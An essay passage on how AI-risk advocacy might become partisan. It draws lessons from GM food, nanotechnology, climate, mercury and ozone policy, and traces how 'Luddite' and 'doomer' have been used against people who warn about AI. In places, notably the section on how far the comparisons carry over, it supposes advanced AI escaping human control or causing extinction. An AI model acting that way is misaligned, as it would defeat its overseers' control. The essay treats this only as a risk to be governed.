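Almost everyone who argues about AI and party politics mentions climate change. ChristianKl's comments of 2013 also relied on genetically modified (GM) food and mercury pollution. Nanotechnology is another natural comparison, because its best-known promoter also described how it might destroy life on Earth. The ozone layer is relevant too, because governments of left and right agreed to protect it. Scholars have studied all five cases, and several of the cases support a different lesson from the one people usually draw.

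### Genetic engineering

ChristianKl thought that genetic engineering had real dangers, but that many self-described sceptics and atheists felt a duty to defend it because other people wrongly believed all GM food was poisonous. The opponent in *MIRI strategy* asked whether the scaremongering had stopped anyone in the field from understanding the dangers. ChristianKl answered that biology is complicated, and that someone who engineers a potato plant to make insecticide in its leaves might find it in the potato too. Other users pointed out that plants have made their own poisons for hundreds of millions of years. Nobody gave an example of a geneticist who had overlooked a danger because of the scaremongering.

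Molecular biologists themselves raised the alarm in 1974, when a group of them asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and federal guidelines followed in 1976. That summer the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who often quarrelled with Harvard, warned that its laboratories might produce a monster. The city council suspended the riskier experiments for some months, then followed the advice of a panel of residents and let them resume under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Some scientists did react against the alarm. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 appeal, and biologists lobbied successfully against the bills that Congress considered in 1977 and 1978.

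In 2015, when GM food had been on sale for two decades, the Pew Research Center reported that 88 per cent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought it safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults. This was the widest gap on any question Pew put to both groups. But scientists can reject the claim that GM food is poisonous and still look for other hazards. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that GM foods on the market were worse for health than conventional ones, but they also called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem.

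A 2009 *Nature* article by the journalist Emily Waltz provides some evidence of the reaction ChristianKl feared. It describes how researchers were treated after publishing unwelcome findings about GM crops. In 2007 the ecologist Emma Rosi-Marshall had reported that debris from insecticidal maize washed into streams and might harm caddisflies. Other scientists attacked her paper with unusual ferocity, and several researchers told similar stories. After years of bad arguments from campaigners, some defenders of the technology had evidently come to treat a modest ecological finding as an attack.

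In 1999 a team at Cornell University reported that monarch butterfly caterpillars died after eating leaves dusted with pollen from insecticidal maize. Protesters adopted the butterfly as a symbol, while many scientists thought the experiment unrealistic. American and Canadian researchers then measured how much pollen caterpillars encounter in and around fields. In 2001 they concluded that the risk from the common maize varieties was negligible, but that one variety, which growers were already abandoning, had much more toxic pollen. Public alarm had therefore led to better knowledge of the danger, at least where a season or two of fieldwork could settle the question.

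Opposition to GM crops had a much larger effect on what farmers could grow. European governments approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and one insect-resistant maize, grown mostly in Spain, has accounted for nearly all GM farming in the European Union since. In August 2013, protesters in the Philippines destroyed a trial plot of golden rice, which is engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. The government approved the rice for cultivation in 2021, and a court stopped it in 2024. The European campaign kept a profitable technology off most of a continent's farms for a generation, while farmers in the Americas planted GM crops on a vast scale. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down could regard the campaign as a model, though a partial ban is much less useful against a danger that could spread from any one country.

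GM food is evidence against the prediction that wide concern without understanding turns partisan. Philip Fernbach and colleagues found in 2019 that the most extreme opponents of GM food knew the least about science and genetics but thought they knew the most. Yet two decades of poorly informed concern had not produced a partisan gap by 2016, when Pew found that 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats thought GM food was worse for health. A federal labelling law passed that year with votes from both parties.

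### Nanotechnology and grey goo

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In a chapter on dangers, Drexler warned that tough self-copying machines could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust, a danger known as the "grey goo problem". The warning took up only a small part of the book, which was mostly enthusiastic.

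The phrase "grey goo" reached a wide public much later. Bill Joy, a leading computer scientist, wrote about the danger in a 2000 essay, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) was about a swarm of tiny machines that kill people. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later denied using the phrase. That year a Canadian campaign group called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials, mainly because nobody had tested whether the particles were toxic.

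By then most people working in nanotechnology meant something else by the word. President Clinton had announced a national research programme in 2000, and most of its money went to chemists, physicists and materials scientists who made very small particles and structures and had no plans to build assemblers. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and a prominent supporter of the programme, argued that assemblers were impossible because a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. In a published exchange with Drexler in December 2003, Smalley wrote that Drexler and people around him had "scared our children". The same month President Bush signed a law giving the programme about $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of Drexler's kind of manufacturing, but Congress changed it to a study of molecular self-assembly,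 which chemists already practised.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular-scale manufacturing would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines. A small stationary factory would be more efficient and easier to control. Building a runaway machine would be difficult and serve no commercial purpose, so the more pressing danger was that someone would deliberately use the technology to make weapons. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

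Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a lurid warning that harmed the person who gave it. Drexler's programme received very little of the new money, and it became unwise for a young chemist to mention assemblers. The warning was only part of the reason. Smalley also had technical objections, and scientists competing for a large budget had good reason to distance themselves from a speculative project. Anti-technology campaigners had little to do with it. Drexler was an enthusiast who had supplied the frightening image himself, much as Yudkowsky himself put off multifoliaterose's friends. The backlash did not stop research on more likely hazards. When the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the field in 2004, they set self-copying machines aside and recommended more work on the toxicity of nanoparticles, which governments then funded.

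Leaders in nanotechnology also wanted to know how the public would react as it learned more. Polls showed that the few Americans who had heard of nanotechnology mostly liked it, so it seemed likely that the rest would too. Braman, Kahan and colleagues tested this with about 1,850 Americans in December 2006 and reported the experiment in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) and in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), published in *Nature Nanotechnology*. More than 80 per cent of the participants had heard little or nothing about the subject, yet according to a research brief from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), about 90 per cent had an immediate opinion on whether the risks outweighed the benefits.

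About 1,500 people read only a two-sentence definition before giving their opinion. About 350 others also read one paragraph on benefits, such as lighter materials and new treatments for disease, and one on risks, such as harm from breathing in particles and the use of invisible monitoring devices. Neither paragraph mentioned grey goo or any politician. The researchers had measured the participants' values with 30 questions. "Individualists" dislike interference with markets and private choices, and "communitarians" give more weight to collective needs. "Hierarchs" are comfortable with differences of rank, and "egalitarians" are not. The table shows the average answers in the 2008 paper, from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

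| Group | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The information did not change the average level of worry, but it pushed people with different values in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists began slightly more worried than egalitarian communitarians and ended up clearly less worried. Braman and colleagues also found that people who already knew about nanotechnology were less worried about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power. They concluded that familiarity had not caused these people's enthusiasm for nanotechnology, and that individualists were both more inclined to read about new technology and less inclined to fear it.

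This result weakens the hope that a clear, fair pamphlet will keep AI risk out of politics, and suggests that an issue can divide people before any politician mentions it. But the shifts were small, at 0.16 points each on a scale three points long, and the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant. Reading two paragraphs also falls far short of real understanding. The researchers warned that nanotechnology could follow the same course as nuclear power but said that this was not inevitable, and it did not happen. Twenty years later, nanotechnology is used in sunscreen and computer chips, and neither party has a notable position on it.

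### Carbon dioxide

Global warming became a partisan issue. Before the 1997 negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, Republican and Democratic voters held much the same beliefs about global warming. According to Gallup, the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the share who worried a great deal about it grew from 14 percentage points in 2000 to 49 in 2017.

A common explanation for climate scepticism is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spent decades spreading doubt, and journalists gave the doubters equal time. Merkley and Stecula proposed a rival explanation, a backlash against Democrats. To test it, they combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one going back to 1986. They used software to count party cues in the news over the same period and examined how the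 two measures moved together. In *Unbalanced*, a Breakthrough Institute article for general readers, they report that cues from leading Democrats appeared to come before increases in Republican scepticism.

By their count, Democrats appeared at various times in more than half of news stories about climate change, and at least 90 per cent of Democratic messages supported climate science or policies to limit warming. Cues from Republicans became less common after 2001 and eventually appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of stories. Republican messages were also mixed: fewer than 20 per cent cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency, although by Obama's second term more than 40 per cent opposed either the science or action on it. Organised deniers appeared in no more than a quarter of articles. A Republican who followed the news therefore heard about the climate mainly from scientists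 and Democrats. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president whom about 75 per cent of Republicans disliked, released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006 and the next year featured in more than half of Fox News's stories about climate change.

Polls and news counts can't rule out some third influence on both, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more sceptical views. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how closely conservatives followed the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about global warming, but made no difference to their views on evolution. That fits an explanation based on political messages much better than one based on ignorance, because people who paid no attention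 would have missed the messages.

According to the Breakthrough Institute article, almost 60 per cent of relevant climate coverage carried messages from experts who agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with about 30 per cent for GM food. Among stories that quoted an expert, 17 per cent of those on climate included a dissenting expert, compared with roughly 40 per cent of those on GM food. The public received a more accurate account of climate change than of GM food, yet divided by party over climate change. ChristianKl was right that a scientific issue can turn partisan when it becomes prominent, but poor public understanding does not seem to have been the cause.

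Party cues may not explain all of the change. Part of the gap had opened by 2000, well before Gore's film. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that the cues in real news reports barely change most people's views on policy, which suggests that experiments with a clear, isolated cue exaggerate its effect. Repeated cues could still add up over ten years. Republicans may also have been reacting to the proposed remedies. In an experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, published in 2014, 55 per cent of Republicans accepted a statement about rising temperatures when the suggested solution relied on free markets, but only 22 per cent did when it relied on regulation. If so, a more popular spokesman than Gore would have made only a limited difference, because Republicans would still have disliked a carbon tax.

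The industry campaign may also have mattered, by influencing Republican politicians more than voters. Merkley and Stecula accept this possibility, and blame leading Republicans for staying quiet while their supporters grew more sceptical. That supports the advice to cultivate champions for AI safety in both parties early, since not all Democrats can be expected to keep silent.

The partisan gap made legislation harder. A bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 by 219 votes to 212 but failed in the Senate. In 2022 Democrats passed a large package of clean energy subsidies without a single Republican vote, using the budget procedure that avoids the need for 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans used the same procedure in 2025 to cut back much of it. One party can therefore pass major laws alone, but a company deciding where to build a factory cannot count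 on those laws lasting.

### Mercury

ChristianKl contrasted this record with the one on mercury, which coal-fired power plants emit and which damages the developing brain. ChristianKl claimed that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under Obama had been very effective on mercury because it was not a politically charged issue. But no power plant had yet had to comply with the new limits at the time of the comment, and the limits were controversial in the Senate.

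The EPA announced the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in December 2011. Six months later Senator Jim Inhofe, a Republican, forced a vote on whether to take up a resolution cancelling them. The motion failed by 46 votes to 53, with all but five Republicans in favour and all but five Democrats against (Willingham, 2012, *Senate Rejects Inhofe's Disapproval Resolution of EPA's Mercury Rule*). Inhofe described the rule as part of a war on coal, gas and oil. Obama promised a veto, and Mitt Romney, soon to be the Republican candidate for president, also opposed the rule (Berg, 2012, *New York Times*). This was more than a year before the LessWrong thread.

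The dispute was already old by then, and it continues. Reilly (2023), in *EPA undoes Trump-era power plant rollback*, called it a saga "perhaps unmatched in Clean Air Act history". The table traces it from the 1990 law that required the EPA to regulate these emissions if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". Most of the history up to 2020 comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Mercury and Air Toxics Regulations* (2020).

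| Year | President | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | George H. W. Bush | Congress orders a study of toxic emissions from power plants |
| 2000 | Clinton | The EPA finds regulation appropriate and necessary |
| 2005 | George W. Bush | The EPA reverses the finding and sets up a voluntary trading scheme |
| 2008 | George W. Bush | A federal court strikes down the reversal and the scheme |
| 2012 | Obama | The EPA formally publishes the new limits |
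| 2015 | Obama | The Supreme Court rules that the EPA should have considered cost, but leaves the limits in force |
| 2016 | Obama | The EPA considers cost and confirms its finding |
| 2020 | Trump | The EPA reverses the finding but keeps the limits |
| 2023 | Biden | The EPA restores the finding |
| 2024 | Biden | The EPA tightens the limits |
| 2026 | Trump | The EPA repeals the 2024 changes and keeps the 2012 limits |

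Every change of party in the White House since 2001 has eventually brought a change of policy. The EPA (2026) announced the latest under the headline "EPA Continues to Reverse Democrats' War on Beautiful Clean Coal". But even this EPA kept the limits that Obama's EPA had written. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Loosens Biden Mercury Emission Limits for Coal Plants* (2026) quotes an official fact sheet that calls them "highly effective, and robust". So ChristianKl was right that the mercury rules would succeed, but wrong about why.

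One reason is the 1990 law, which a Republican president signed after it passed the House 401 to 25 and the Senate 89 to 10. It gave the EPA a duty to act that later administrations found hard to escape. To take power plants off the list of regulated sources, the agency must show that their emissions fall below certain levels of risk. In 2020 it admitted that removing them was extremely unlikely ever to be lawful, and it concluded that the limits remain as long as the plants are listed. Campaigners therefore did not need a new vote in Congress, which they would probably have lost.

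The cost of compliance also fell. Evans, Palmer and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Role of Retrospective Analysis in an Era of Deregulation* that natural gas became unexpectedly cheap, so power companies burned less coal and fitted pollution controls to less than half of the generating capacity that the EPA had predicted. Companies could not recover what they had spent on the equipment if the rule was repealed, and three utilities went to court against the 2020 reversal. Industry had also adapted to most of the 2024 changes before they took effect. Hart-Curran (2026) notes in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* that commenters cited the EPA's own finding that 93 per cent of the industry already met the tighter limit on particles. Even so, the EPA expects repealing the 2024 changes to raise mercury emissions by 23 per cent in 2030.

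Carbon dioxide had none of these advantages. A power company can buy equipment to filter mercury out of a chimney, whereas the cheapest way to emit much less carbon dioxide is usually to burn less coal. The two disputes therefore differed greatly in cost but little in partisanship, so comparing them can't show that partisanship caused the different outcomes. The mercury case does give some support to passing AI laws before the parties divide, because a broad law from a calmer period let regulators act 22 years later, when Congress almost certainly would not have.

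### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained them, and the government banned most such sprays in 1978. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in production. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to none during the presidency of Ronald Reagan, who had come to office promising less regulation. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out, and every country eventually joined.

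People who value good communication can cite the ozone hole, which gave the public a vivid image. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2000 that it caught on because it fitted ideas people already had, of a shield with a hole in it that let dangerous rays through. Skin cancer, the consequence, was familiar and frightening, and nobody needed to understand atmospheric chemistry. AI risk has no comparable image, except perhaps the robots in films, which people who warn about the risk would prefer the public not to think of.

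The visible evidence, however, arrived too late to explain the whole agreement. Governments signed a preliminary treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists announced the hole over Antarctica. When negotiators met in Montreal, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. The hole created urgency, and confirmation of its cause helped turn partial cuts into a ban. But the first commitments were based on a theory and computer models, which should encourage people who worry that nobody will act on AI until a disaster has happened.

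Costs and benefits to the United States probably explain better than psychology why Reagan supported the Montreal ozone treaty while his party was hostile to the Kyoto climate treaty. In a 2007 comparison of the two, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on official estimates that the ozone treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would still have been enormous if the country had acted alone. Estimates for Kyoto put the country's costs far above its benefits.

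Substitutes mattered too, and their development depended partly on regulation. Spray cans could use other gases at once, which made the 1978 ban easy. Replacements for refrigeration were much harder to develop. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had looked for them in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. In 1986 it said that it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The prospect of regulation thus helped to create the replacements that made compliance affordable, and a producer with a head start on them stood to gain from a ban on CFCs.

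Even then, not everyone agreed. In 1995 House Republicans held a hearing that cast doubt on the science, and Tom DeLay, one of their leaders, proposed repealing the ban. But industry had nearly finished switching, and the proposal failed. As with mercury, a party cue had little effect once companies had paid to comply.

The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol separates the effect of cost from that of subject matter better than the original treaty does. Many of the replacements for CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well. Few issues were more partisan than climate policy, yet the US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American manufacturers had developed the next generation of coolants and wanted the treaty. The amendment also attracted little public attention, which may have helped,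 as the idea of Secret Congress suggests. But even an obscure treaty would have been very unlikely to win 21 Republican votes if it had threatened a large industry.

### How far the comparisons carry over

People choose historical comparisons because they already know how they turned out, and we cannot tell from five cases that differ in so many ways which cause mattered most. American parties were also less hostile to each other in 1987 and 1990 than they are today, so an AI treaty with the merits of the Montreal Protocol might not get 83 votes to none now.

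AI also has few of the features that helped with ozone and mercury. Regulators can measure mercury in a chimney and ozone from a satellite, but they have no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping human control. No law passed when politics was calmer obliges an agency to act. The closest equivalent to a substitute for CFCs would be AI that is demonstrably safe and as useful as the most advanced models, which safety researchers are trying to make. If they succeed, companies that have already adopted their methods may support rules that require them, as DuPont came to support a ban on CFCs. If the only safe course is to stop development, companies will have no substitute to sell, and the politics will be more like those of coal. AI does resemble CFCs in having a few large producers, which would be easier to supervise under a treaty than millions of drivers and farmers.

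Nanotechnology also differs from AI in that its leading scientists had strong reasons to ridicule grey goo, and almost all of them did. Several heads of AI companies and some of the field's most honoured researchers have publicly said that AI might cause human extinction, so students can hear the idea from them as well as from cranks. People who warn of this risk are therefore less likely to be isolated as Drexler was, although they could be if those leaders and researchers changed their minds.

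A more general objection is that the climate comparison is based on one country, the United States. Most governments accept climate science whichever party is in office, and international negotiations have continued through several changes of American policy. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories, despite partisan division over climate change in the United States. People who make this objection doubt that partisanship is the main reason for slow progress on the climate, and see no reason to plan an international campaign about AI around the habits of American voters.

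The factual part of the objection is mostly right. In a 2022 Pew survey of 19 countries, people on the left were generally more likely than those on the right to consider climate change a major threat, but the difference was largest in the United States, at more than 60 percentage points. Tesler also used differences between countries to show that public doubts depend on how common ideological cues are. Division therefore comes from particular politicians and media rather than being an automatic response to alarming science. It can still occur elsewhere, as in Australia, which introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it two years later, after an election fought largely on the subject.

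The objection is weaker for AI, because the United States matters more to AI than to climate change. It produces roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so other countries can make most of the cuts in emissions without it. But American companies build the most powerful AI systems, and a strict law in Germany would not prevent one of them from training a dangerous model in Texas. Europe can set conditions for selling AI in its own market, and China could restrain its own developers, but neither can make up for a Congress that cannot act.

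Britain's climate policy suggests how long agreement between parties might last. Only a handful of MPs voted against its Climate Change Act in 2008, and governments of both main parties kept to it. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Seventeen years of consensus was too short for tackling climate change, which will take most of a century. The same period would cover more than half of the 30 years that ChristianKl thought a reasonable planning horizon for AI, and most or all of the 10 to 20 years that the AI researcher in the same thread allowed.

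## "Luddite" as a charge against people who warn about AI

ChristianKl feared that winning over people in Greenpeace would associate AI risk with Luddites. By then, critics had been calling people Luddites for warning about AI for at least 13 years, and their best-known targets were computer scientists and technology executives.

The label was already common in arguments about other technologies. MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) observed that people often began even timid criticism with "I'm no Luddite, but", and argued that the word shut sceptics out of policy debates. Its example was a panel on computers in schools. An advisory council to President Clinton filled the panel almost entirely with enthusiasts and invited neither Neil Postman nor Larry Cuban, two prominent doubters. This is evidence that the council ignored doubters, but not that it did so because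 of the label.

### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy knew technology well when he warned about its dangers. He had been the main designer of Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system, and co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves and escape control. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030.

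Joy centred the opening of the essay on a passage headed "The New Luddite Challenge", which he had found in a book by Ray Kurzweil. It predicts that people will let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until society is too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil revealed only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy wrote that Kaczynski was "clearly a Luddite", but that saying so did not dismiss the argument. Later, after describing his own career, Joy said he trusted it was clear that he was not a Luddite himself.

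On 13 March 2000, Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, told a mailing list of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, that Bill Joy's essay was "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and that the only bizarre thing about it was that Joy had written it. A reply the next day, *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (2000), complained that Joy had ignored the poor people who would suffer if economic growth stopped, and suggested that he give away his fortune and try subsistence farming. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, took "New Luddite" to be Joy's name for his own concerns. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) blamed "sensationalists", or perhaps Sun's business rivals, for seizing on the essay's Kaczynski quotation when the essay was mainly about self-replication.

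Better-known critics of Joy did not use the label. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, introduced him with the words "No luddite". They objected that he had ignored the role of society. Genetically modified crops, for example, had seemed unstoppable a year earlier, but their makers were now struggling with boycotts. Brown and Duguid were grateful for Joy's warning because such warnings help to provoke these reactions. Virginia Postrel was much harsher. In Reason's *Joy, to the World*, she argued that enforcing Joy's ban would mean watching every garage and basement on the planet, and described his essay as an attack on the open society, but she never called him a Luddite. Not everyone attacked Joy. A news report by Markoff (2000) presented the essay as a plea for restraint from one of the country's leading technical authorities.

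Most of this hostility was directed at Joy's remedy of "relinquishment", under which scientists would give up research on the most dangerous technologies. People who believe in technological progress were bound to object. His reception therefore doesn't show how people would have responded to an equally eminent person who wanted the research to continue.

### Transhumanists on both ends of the charge

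Many early writers on AI risk were transhumanists, who were more used to accusing others of Luddism than to being accused of it. A review in The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, describes a book by James Hughes as full of polemics against "BioLuddites". Another contributor to the journal called himself and his colleagues "supposedly Luddites" while mocking Michael Anissimov, an advocate of friendly AI whose blog was infected with malware. The contributor, who had studied computer science, thought it laughable that anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a superhuman mind when people could not keep malware off a blog. Here the supposed Luddite was the one who doubted that humans could control advanced AI, and he was arguing against a technophile.

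Yudkowsky belonged to the same circles. *Re: Bill Joy again* (2001) quotes him as saying that the threats Joy described were more or less real but his remedies were unworkable, and that if aliens landed, Joy would scream and run around in circles. On another mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to solve the AI problem as quickly as possible. He thought friendly AI should come before advanced nanotechnology, because it would probably make nanotechnology safe, whereas nanotechnology would make the AI problem much worse. Someone with these views would be unlikely to see himself as a Luddite.

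His institute was accused of Luddism anyway. While MIRI still used the name Singularity Institute, a LessWrong commenter called its outlook a particularly lethal form of Luddism, because it appealed to former technophiles. The commenter feared that at best fewer people would work on real progress, and at worst regulation would end progress entirely. Another user replied that the institute opposed only building general AI without an explicit effort to make it friendly, and had no objection to cheap energy, medicine or better software. The critic answered that an official statement saying so would significantly improve their opinion of the institute. But a third participant, who shared the institute's concerns, said that nanotechnology without a friendly superintelligence would be "nothing but a disaster". The critic's suspicion had some basis, since people who think one technology could kill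 everyone may well come to think the same of another.

The anonymous *Re: Bill Joy again* also proposes using the label deliberately. It urges supporters of technology to oversimplify, to repeat slogans such as "Luddites = Death", and to associate their opponents in the public mind with masked terrorists burning medical laboratories. It recommends starting with the least charismatic opponents, and describes Joy as "probably not a good target, too media savvy". This was one person's suggestion, and there is no sign that anyone carried it out. But it assumes, as ChristianKl did, that some messengers are much easier to discredit than others.

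### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave annual Luddite Awards for what it considered the year's worst ideas for obstructing technology. In December 2015 it published ten nominees and invited the public to vote (ITIF, 2015). The nominees included "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, campaigners against "killer robots", states that limited automatic licence plate readers, and the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified (GM) food. AI risk was therefore already being grouped with opposition to GM food, without anyone having to recruit Greenpeace.

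On 19 January, ITIF (2016) announced that AI "alarmists" had won its annual Luddite Award with 27 per cent of the vote. Its president, Robert Atkinson, argued that talk of doomsday frightens politicians and the public into supporting less research and adopting less AI, which hurts productivity, jobs and wages. He objected in particular to Elon Musk's remark that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Asked whether Musk and Stephen Hawking were themselves Luddites, Atkinson's answer was "No, of course not", but he said they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society. Bolton (2016) reported this in the Independent, using the Luddite label in the headline and including Atkinson's qualification in the article.

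Stuart Russell, the AI textbook author, and the physicist Max Tegmark had answered the nomination three days after it appeared, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They wrote that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the work ITIF was attacking. They argued that the charge would also cover Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, a founder of control theory, since both had said that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity, and that the word "Luddite" had lost its meaning if it applied to such people. The aim, they wrote, was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue, because an accident might destroy public confidence.

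The point about Turing and Wiener rebuts the charge of Luddism, but not Atkinson's later claim that admirers of technology can still help its enemies. Russell and Tegmark had a better argument against that claim, which was that investment in AI had reached a record during two years of heated debate about its dangers. They cited the billion dollars promised to OpenAI, much of it by Musk. This is good evidence against ITIF's fear that alarm would reduce funding, but it won't reassure people who think AI companies are moving too fast, since alarm had helped to fund another such company.

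The promise not to slow anything down ended in March 2023, when Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Russell signed it. AI had become far more capable by then, which is a legitimate reason to change one's mind. But advocates of a pause can no longer answer the charge of Luddism by saying that they only want AI research to go well. They have to argue that restraint is justified in this case, as Joy did.

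Others defended the winners of the "Luddite" Awards. Nature's *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016) called machines improving themselves beyond human control an extreme scenario that "cannot be discounted", but considered other risks, such as mass surveillance, more immediate. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* asked whether supporters of the Montreal Protocol were Luddites too.

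Prominent AI researchers also used the charge. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who compared fear of AI to the fear of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Russell replied that this was like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out that fission needs controlling, and attributed much of his colleagues' resistance to tribalism. Etzioni's view matters more than ITIF's to ChristianKl's argument about bright students, because students are much more likely to take their opinions from leading researchers than from a think tank. But Etzioni was answering Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers, so their fears may have been easier to attribute to ignorance than Russell's.

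### From "Luddite" to "doomer"

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He described the fear of AI as a moral panic and divided those spreading it into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from the prohibition of alcohol. Baptists sincerely believe that society needs new restrictions, while bootleggers expect to make money from them. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports his explanation that a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised his view as Luddites coming out of the woodwork with every new technology, but that was the reporter's wording. In the essay, Andreessen described people who work on AI safety as paid to be doomers.

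Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October, and Fortune (2023) placed him in the "anti-Frankenstein camp". The manifesto described "existential risk", sustainability and tech ethics as names for a long campaign against technology. Like ITIF, Andreessen grouped AI risk with causes that most people who worried about it had never taken up.

The language of doom was not new either. Brown and Duguid had put "doom-and-gloom" in their title in 2000, while saying that Joy was not a Luddite. By 2025 "doomer" was a common insult in American arguments over AI policy. That August David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the doomers' story had turned out to be wrong. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained on a podcast that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a doomer narrative, and that it was discouraging investment.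 Atkinson had made a similar complaint ten years before, but about "Luddites". These few examples can't show how far "doomer" has replaced "Luddite", but opponents have a good reason to prefer the newer word.

Choosing a messenger with a distinguished career in computing is a much better defence against the old label, "Luddite", than against the new one, "doomer". "Luddite" describes a person's attitude to technology, and such a career is strong evidence against it. But "doomer" describes what a person predicts. Someone who has designed an operating system may still expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and can hardly deny being a doomer while warning about extinction.

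### Reclaiming the Luddites

Other writers have tried to make "Luddite" a compliment. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), presents the original Luddites as skilled workers with a justified grievance against factory owners, and compares them to people whose work technology companies now control or replace. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* draws on Merchant to argue that a Luddite today is someone who demands that technology serve the many rather than the few. An article in Fortune (2023) defended the original Luddites and recalled the nomination of Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky goes further in *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* (2024), arguing that regulation alone is not enough and that "neo-Luddism" could supply some of the vocabulary for dealing with AI.

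Adopting the name might weaken the insult, but it would not necessarily help people who worry about extinction. Merchant's Luddites wanted a say over machines that worked as intended, and their complaint would stand even if every AI system were perfectly obedient. In a *Los Angeles Times* column of March 2023, Merchant argued that AI companies encourage apocalyptic fears because they make the product seem powerful. Safety researchers who called themselves Luddites would be allying themselves with people who think their main concern is partly a sales pitch. Skidelsky does take the larger dangers seriously, but his neo-Luddite begins by asking why rich societies still try to maximise economic growth. In the United States that question appeals mainly to the left, and it is close to what ITIF had already accused neo-Luddites of.

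### Whether the label did any damage

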